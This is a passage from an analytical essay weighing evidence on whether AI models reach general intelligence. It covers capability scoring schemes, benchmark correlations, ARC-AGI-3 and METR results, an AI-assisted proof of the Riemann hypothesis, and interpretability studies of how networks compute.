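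Keller and Eisenmann answer that people also differ in how much of this ability they have, so a machine that fails may still have some of it. They cite an experiment by Pi and colleagues, who found that many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. In those cases the model had failed to infer that the person could see the popcorn, which is different from being unable to represent a belief.

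This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a few failures that an ability is absent. But it doesn't show that machines are on the human continuum, because variation among people is evidence only about people. A machine could get a middling score on a test of theory of mind by a method that no human uses, and extending that method might never bring it up to an adult's level.

### Ten abilities and one score

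Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI combines scores for separate abilities. They took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many tests and finding which results were correlated. They divided each ability into narrower ones. The ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, consist of four for induction, two for deduction, two for theory of mind, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback.

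An examiner decides whether a model can do each kind of task, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact questions, but two examiners may give different scores. The table shows the points that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, out of ten for each ability:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
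|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
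| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the odd picture out | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still shows scores for only these two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its figures for a leading model from the same table. Newer models would probably score higher, but nobody seems to have published a full profile of one.

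The theory behind the test specifies which abilities people have but not how much each should count. Aguilera Briones points out that the weights, the changes made to human tests and the rule for combining scores are all open to choice. Planning, for example, is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

Hendrycks and colleagues also dropped six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch and movement, from a longer list. If each of the six counted as much as each of the other ten, and GPT-5 scored zero on all six, its total would fall from 57 to 36 percent. They had a good reason to leave these abilities out, since they wanted to measure the mind and not the body, but the score still depends on which abilities are counted.

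### How weights reverse a ranking

Imagine two systems tested on three abilities, with invented scores:

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Memory storage | Average with equal weights | Average if memory storage counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 80 | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| System B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

System A wins if knowledge, reasoning and memory storage count equally. System B wins if memory storage counts for more than about 44 percent of the total and the other two abilities split the rest equally. Further testing of A and B could not settle which weights are right. An employer who needs answers to unconnected questions would choose A, and one who needs a colleague for a year-long project might choose B.

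The rule for combining scores matters as well. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Fourati instead uses a family of averages of the ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀:

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* give the weakest scores more influence. At *p* = 0, where the formula itself breaks down, Fourati uses the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Averaging the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 reduces GPT-4 from 27 to 7 percent and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total above.)

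This rule also depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. Replacing them with 1 percent would have given 39 percent.

Some comparisons don't depend on any of these choices. GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. A machine with full marks in every ability would score 100 percent under any weights and under Fourati's rule. Human level can therefore be a clear standard without a single scale, if it means matching a well-educated adult in every ability on an agreed list. The weights matter for machines that fall short in some ability, which may include all present ones. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile because a system could score 90 percent and still be unable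 to remember anything new.

### Test scores that rise together

The weights given to different abilities would hardly matter if a model that was good at one thing was good at everything, and language models come fairly close to this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the rankings of models on well-known tests, called benchmarks. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, it was 0.68.

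This agreement lets Epoch AI merge dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If *α* is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73 percent. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores, which in this case were 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

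Epoch AI fixes the scale of its capability index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no true zero, so GPT-5's higher score does not mean it is 15 percent more capable. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that equal differences on the index need not be equal differences in capability, just as the difference between IQs of 85 and 100 may not match the difference between 115 and 130.

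Researchers can also test the formula. If one number captures a model's capability, the more capable of two models should do better on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that this was roughly true, with exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. They write that a single number "of course" does not capture everything and that they chose it for simplicity.

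Other researchers have calculated how much of the variation in models' scores one common factor could account for. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the share is

(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

so five unrelated tests give 20 percent and five perfectly correlated ones give 100 percent. Krakauer found a share of 90 percent for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and code. Part of this came from the models' ages. In a group of children aged four to fourteen, height, vocabulary and running speed all rise together because the older children have more of each, and newer models likewise beat older ones on nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the average correlation was 0.71 and the share was (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or about 77 percent.

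Larger studies give broadly similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports about 66 percent for 591 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a set of newer benchmarks. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60 percent. The models in these studies range from very weak to very strong, which raises the correlations, so the higher figures don't mean that models are more general than people.

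The number of factors also depends on the models and tests chosen. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), studied 29 models and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The tests in that study still correlated with one another at 0.56 on average, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

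A common factor in benchmark scores can have two causes, which Epoch AI calls deep and contingent. In the deep case, one underlying ability improves everything a model does. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI also found a weak second factor, which it called "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. At the time, these models were good at long computer tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because their developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent case.

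Ilić and Gignac draw a similar distinction when they ask whether their factor is intelligence or achievement (knowledge and skills already acquired). According to Krakauer, they favour achievement because they found little evidence of the ability to solve new problems.

### Whether people are on the same scale as models

A common factor describes how the members of one group differ from one another, so outsiders may not fit on the same scale. Cars with a higher top speed also tend to accelerate faster. A horse is slower than any of them but can jump a fence, and it has no natural place in a ranking of cars.

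In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried adding people to Ho and colleagues' scale, treating each group of people as another model. With all the benchmarks included, the average human ranked above experts with PhDs, because the scale rates a task as difficult if models do badly on it. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense and simple visual puzzles, which are easy for humans but were hard for AI for a long time, while the experts had taken tests of advanced science. The results made sense only after the researchers removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, leaving mainly technical and scientific ones. On that reduced scale, experts were level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

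Missing data partly explains the odd result, since most groups of people had only two to four scores. When the researchers filled the gaps with estimates, most of the expert groups moved above the average human, but the average human still came out higher than seemed right. The researchers also concluded that people and models needed several scales rather than one.

The common factor also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks. Factor analysis works on differences between models, so a test on which they all score zero contributes nothing. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, although GPT-5 scored much higher overall. Successive models could keep scoring higher on a single index without gaining such an ability, so a strong common factor among models is not evidence that they differ from people only in degree.

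## Does performance carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Anyone who wants to use a machine in place of a person needs to know how it will do on untested tasks. Chen and colleagues expect success to carry over, because they think general intelligence best explains why one model does well at conversation, law and olympiad mathematics. Marcus and his co-authors expect much less of it to carry over, because developers train models on the tests themselves or on similar material. Others expect success to carry over only to work that a computer can check.

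That view reflects how developers now train LLMs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a mathematical problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This kind of training is much harder to apply to business plans or new research directions, because no program can reliably check whether they are good. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have accelerated in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check.

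### Practising for the test

A test score is misleading if the model has already seen the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose that a share *c* of the questions was in the training text and the model remembers all the answers. If it can answer a share *a* of questions it hasn't seen, then

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

A model that can answer half of all new questions would score 60 percent if a fifth of the test had leaked.

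Contamination can also make a retrieved answer look like a discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems. The mathematician who keeps the list of problems pointed out that the model had only found solutions in existing papers, and OpenAI deleted the post, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

The usual protection is to keep the questions secret. ARC Prize publishes some of its puzzles for practice but reports the leading scores only on hidden ones, according to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It also tests the puzzles on people, and each puzzle in its second series, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training.

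Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't stop developers from generating thousands of similar ones and training on those, much as a student works through old exam papers. This training produces real skill, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of ability on other tasks. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 36 percent on the public puzzles. Nobody would call such a small network generally intelligent, so a similar score is weak evidence of general intelligence in a large one.

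### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is much harder to practise for because each game has its own rules and the player has to discover them. A model receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model has to work out which squares form an object, what each action does and how to win. In one game, the player turns out to be in a maze with guards and moving patrols.

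The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games for the first time, then took the median number of actions for each level among those who completed it. A model scores 100 percent if it completes every level of every game without exceeding these medians. The medians exclude people who failed the level, so the standard is somewhat higher than an average person's performance.

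Models did very badly at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows how quickly this changed on the semi-private games:

| Model | Standard set-up | Developer's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 0.43% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
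| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure |

The two set-ups run the same model in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model has to write notes for itself, which are the only part of its reasoning it keeps from one request to the next. OpenAI's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long.

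Memory explains most of Astra's lower score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting. Astra scored at least 96.7 percent on every setting when its reasoning was kept, but between 17.5 and 62.7 percent in the standard set-up. It could evidently work out the games, but often didn't write down enough to continue from. OpenAI had noticed the same thing with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept.

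### The model or the whole system

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to treating 99.9 percent as Astra's own score. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) more cautiously describes 62.7 percent as closer to what the model can do and 99.9 percent as the result of a whole system that OpenAI had optimised.

But a model always needs some harness, even if only the standard one, to feed it the game and carry out its moves. The standard harness also makes the model forget everything except its notes every few moves, which no human player had to do. If a person played an unfamiliar game that way and then did better with their memory back, we would still credit the person with the better result.

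Other harnesses give a model much more help. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With the weights unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 percent. Part of the increase came from rerunning low-scoring games at a higher setting and keeping the better result. More importantly, Zeng and colleagues gave the model a method for solving the games, so they deserve part of the credit for its score. OpenAI's harness only returned to Astra what Astra had worked out.

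Which score matters depends on the claim. If Brockman means that the product people can use is human-level, the 99.9 percent score is relevant evidence. If the question is what growth of the network alone will achieve, the standard score matters too. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up.

### What Astra did in an unfamiliar game

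When its reasoning was kept, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. By ARC Prize's measure, it therefore learned the games from less experience than people did. But it was far less cost-efficient. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they tried. ARC Prize estimated that the energy a player's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity.

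Astra's notes are also evidence against some of the claims about missing capacities. Astra invented a shorthand for the mechanisms in a game and used it to write plans several steps long. In another set-up that let it run code, it wrote programs for the maze game that modelled the patrols, searched for a route and compared its predictions with what happened. Astra therefore predicted the results of its actions in these games, which LeCun says almost no current agent can do. Javed's claim that no machine plans with abstractions it discovered itself also looks doubtful, unless the claim excludes abstractions written in words and code.

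Sutton's objection about learning after training holds up better. Huxiu points out that Astra discards its notation after each game, so it doesn't build up knowledge across games as a person would. ARC Prize adds that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Outsiders also can't tell how much OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. If it did so heavily, the result is weaker evidence that Astra can handle unfamiliar tasks.

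### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, compares models with people on tasks of very different lengths, most of them in software. It pays people with the right expertise to do each task and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

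METR fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the horizon and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 50 percent. Huxiu gives a horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent reliability and 70 minutes at 80 percent, though in an article about GPT-6 Astra. The 12 hours matches METR's estimate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. A curve through both points has a *k* of about 0.6 and gives these results:

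| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The required reliability therefore matters a great deal. Reliability of 50 percent may satisfy a programmer who can check the work and ask for another attempt, but even 80 percent would probably be too low for a company that wants to leave the machine unsupervised.

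*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. Public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours at 50 percent on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If their curves have the same shape as the one above, 27 hours at 50 percent corresponds to about 2.6 hours at 80 percent. The horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

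The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was this wide because the set had few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about the human times. A systematic error in those times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, because an error that raised every human time by 50 percent would also raise every horizon by 50 percent and leave the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't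 test.

### Work without an answer key

Models did much worse on METR's tasks that depend on judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised, but thinks researchers need to do far more work to understand performance on open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may be a lag rather than a fixed limit.

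Astra's scores on other tests follow a similar pattern. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures, which include 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of math problems with definite answers. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3 percent on the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which imitates office procedures. 吴 concludes that Astra still often fails at long tasks with vague goals. That may be right, but the percentages alone don't show this, because 41 percent would be an excellent score on a test where skilled people got 30.

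Epoch AI made a more direct comparison by giving six models work from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of them have the highest scores on its capability index. This casts doubt on using that index as a measure of human-level intelligence.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on how long a research task their models can finish 80 percent of the time. The task lengths estimated from Epoch AI's index and METR's trend were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. With a gap of 33 times, a model estimated to complete ten-hour tasks would complete ordinary work tasks of about 18 minutes.

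Part of this gap probably arises because the two scales time different people. METR's testers know their field but have never seen the task, whereas an employee already knows the company's code and what the boss wants. A task that takes an outsider five hours might take the employee one, so it counts as five hours on METR's scale and one on the company's. A newly hired expert would also fail many office tasks on the first day. Someone would have to give a skilled newcomer the same files and instructions to find out whether the model lacks ability or only background.

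Some failures are harder to explain that way. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, gave staff time off too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. The same article describes an improvement shown in an OpenAI demonstration. An earlier model, asked to make a job-search website for someone changing careers, worked for 13 minutes and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. An employee who asked that would seem more competent, but a model gets no credit for it on tests of how long it can work unaided.

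Common sense is another area where training has no simple answer key. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 psychology experiments that people had already done, on questions such as who is to blame for an accident. They measured agreement with *R*², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's answers account for. On experiments in text, the best model reached 0.59, while two halves of the human participants agreed at 0.93. Larger and newer models did better, but progress was much slower than in mathematics and coding. Because the experiments compare models with people rather than with correct answers, a model could disagree with most people about blame and still give sensible answers. The newest models in the study were from April 2026.

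### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

An open problem is in one way the best test of performance on unfamiliar tasks, because no training text contains the solution. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859 and was the most famous problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the hypothesis is that all the inputs for which the function equals zero lie on one line, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions.

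On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists what was checked: the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code compiles and proves that statement, and it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean.

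Alpöge and Claude both contributed, and it is hard to say how much each did. In August an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Alpöge then worked with Claude for months, choosing the approach and repeatedly redirecting the search. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, notes that Alpöge gave Claude more of the credit.

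Someone could measure Alpöge's contribution by having the same model work with other mathematicians, or alone, and comparing the results. The August attempt isn't a fair comparison, since Claude had much less time and may have been an earlier version. OpenAI's results of October 2026 show that leading models can often solve open problems without an expert's guidance. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's description of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts in the same release. None of those problems was as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

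### Three readings of the proof

Two days after the announcement, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed AGI had arrived. The main reason given in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) is that an AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. This standard is too high, because no human had proved the hypothesis alone in 167 years, and mathematicians who need a collaborator are still generally intelligent. Marcus is right, though, that a joint result can't show what Claude would have achieved alone.

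He has a better argument about Lean and its library, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already formalised. The model has to find the proof, but Lean shows at once when a step fails, so the model can try again until something works. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Someone who tries a new treatment may wait years to learn whether it helped, and even then the answer may be unclear. So the proof doesn't show that Claude would do equally well in those fields.

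Marcus also compares the proof with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which used brute force and led to little outside chess. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had made the same comparison in September about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but he saw a turning point that mathematicians needed to discuss seriously and without rushing. Marcus overlooks the important difference that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a language model that also writes software, answers legal questions and plays unfamiliar games.

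The mathematician Kit Yates draws a much stronger conclusion than Marcus. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the event that showed them AI had passed humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. He compares it to "Move 37", which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and experts at first took for a mistake. The proof is evidence that AI has passed humans in mathematics, at least when it works with an expert. But the tasks people find hardest aren't necessarily the hardest for machines. Calculators overtook everyone at long division decades ago, yet machines still struggle to run a shop. So a machine that has passed people in mathematics may not have passed them at tasks they find easier.

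De Toffoli and Duede object to the proof on philosophical grounds. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that mathematicians should be able to share, follow and learn from a proof. Traditional proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, but they explain why a theorem is true and give other people ideas to use. Alpöge released no readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede therefore think this and similar AI proofs lack most of what makes a proof valuable.

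They are right that certainty and understanding are different, but "empty" is too strong. As Yates points out, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the proof confirms all of them. The proof is also unlikely to stay unreadable. Five days after the announcement, a version of only 76,000 lines appeared, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one too. Torres reports that other number theorists are already discussing what its new ideas might make possible.

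The objection also leaves open whether Claude understood the proof. A proof that no person can follow might come from blind search or from understanding that exceeds ours, and we can't tell which from its length. Mathematicians could find out more by asking Claude for the main ideas and seeing whether those ideas help them, or another copy of Claude, solve a different problem. This would come close to Deutsch's test, which requires a machine to explain how it reached a new theory.

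### Predictions that failed and predictions that held

Several people had predicted what machines would or wouldn't do, and these predictions are better evidence than explanations that came afterwards. ARC Prize expected that even when models could solve its new games, they would need far more actions than people. Astra disproved that six months after the games came out. Forecasters were also wrong about when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, they still expected it in 2035.

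The evidence counts most against the hypothesis that LLMs are stochastic parrots, since they have now solved hundreds of previously unsolved problems. Torres reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that Claude's argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so a defender could say that Claude only recombined existing mathematics. But human mathematicians also build proofs from earlier work, so this defence removes most of the contrast between parrots and people.

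Marcus predicted more successfully in 2024 that methods based on checking answers would help more with mathematics than with other subjects. The results from offices and METR's judgement tasks fit this so far. Still, Häggström includes Marcus among those the proof surprised.

In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours on METR's measure by the end of the year. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra wrote that this forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, but METR had made its tasks harder by then, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

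The evidence for Chen and colleagues' view is mixed. If the models have general intelligence, they should succeed at unfamiliar games and open problems, and they did. They should probably also manage ordinary office work, but there they still fall short of a competent employee. Office work is too large a part of human thinking to count as a small exception, even under Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires a machine to do almost all human cognitive tasks rather than all of them.

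Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree about nearly everything else in the Riemann result, but both think it was possible because answers could be tested. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Marcus thinks few fields are as easy to check as mathematics. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by building better checks for other kinds of work and seeing whether performance there rises as it did in mathematics. ARC Prize is preparing a different test for early 2027, with tasks that require a machine to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

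## What do the networks compute inside?

Two networks with the same test scores may work in very different ways, and Maudlin argued that how a machine produces its answers should affect what we conclude from them. Researchers can now partly determine how a network produces its answers by examining the arithmetic inside it. If they discovered the procedure a model follows, theory and observation would support each other, as they did in Chicago.

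### Reading and altering a network's activity

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can test what information the activations contain by fitting a probe, usually a weighted sum of the activations, to predict some fact about the input. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the network doesn't necessarily use it to produce its output.

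A better test is to alter the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at once, which makes it easier to see what each responds to. The substitute only approximates the original, however.

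When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". They then suppressed these features and activated ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state as an intermediate step, although it also had a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, though the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". A network trained to predict the next word can evidently learn to prepare for words further ahead. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they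 examined.

### A network that learned a general method

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest case of a network learning a general method. The researchers taught a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 100 + 50 is 37 (150 − 113). They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it got nearly all of the rest right.

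The researchers worked out how. The network treats each number as a rotation, as if turning a hand round a dial with 113 marks. It does this at five different rates, moving the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks for each unit. For 100 + 50 at the rate of 14, the steps are:

1. The number 100 turns the hand 1,400 marks, which is twelve full turns and 44 marks. The number 50 turns it 700 marks, which is six full turns and 22 marks.
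2. Together the two rotations end at mark 66, an angle of 210.3°. The network stores sines and cosines rather than angles, so it combines them with the formula cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. This gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, the cosine of 210.3°. A similar formula gives the sine.
3. Each possible answer also has a place on the dial, and its score is the cosine of the angle between that place and mark 66. The answer 37 turns the hand 518 marks, which is four full turns and 66 marks. The angle is zero, so 37 scores 1, the highest possible.

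One rate isn't enough, because the wrong answer 45 ends at mark 65 and scores almost 1 as well. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five rates:

| Marks per unit | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| **Total** | **5.00** | **1.40** |

The real network gives some rates more weight than others. Nanda and colleagues found that removing these five rates from the network's calculations made its answers no better than guesses, while removing everything at other rates improved them slightly.

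Nobody had programmed this method. The network started as something like Block's table and ended with a procedure that worked for sums outside its training data. The procedure began to form before scores on new sums jumped. The jump came only once a training rule that keeps weights small had removed the memorised answers, and without such a rule the network never switched to the procedure. Someone tracking the right internal quantities could have anticipated the improvement, much as Fermi did with *k*. But Nanda and colleagues knew which quantities to track only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network.

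Other networks may solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to different mechanisms for the same sums. Researchers can also miss a neat method by looking for it in the wrong way. Multiplication on such a clock seemed to require a much messier procedure until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a transformer was turning it into addition. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so the network only has to add the exponents to get their product, 3⁵, which is 5.

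### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict well without using the procedure a scientist would hope for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer had to predict the next positions of the star and planets from their earlier positions, given at regular intervals. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

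The simulated planets all obeyed Newton's law of gravitation,

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *F* is the force, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the star and planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned this law should need only a few examples to learn to report forces. They gave it the true forces for 1 percent of the positions in our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest, which it did badly.

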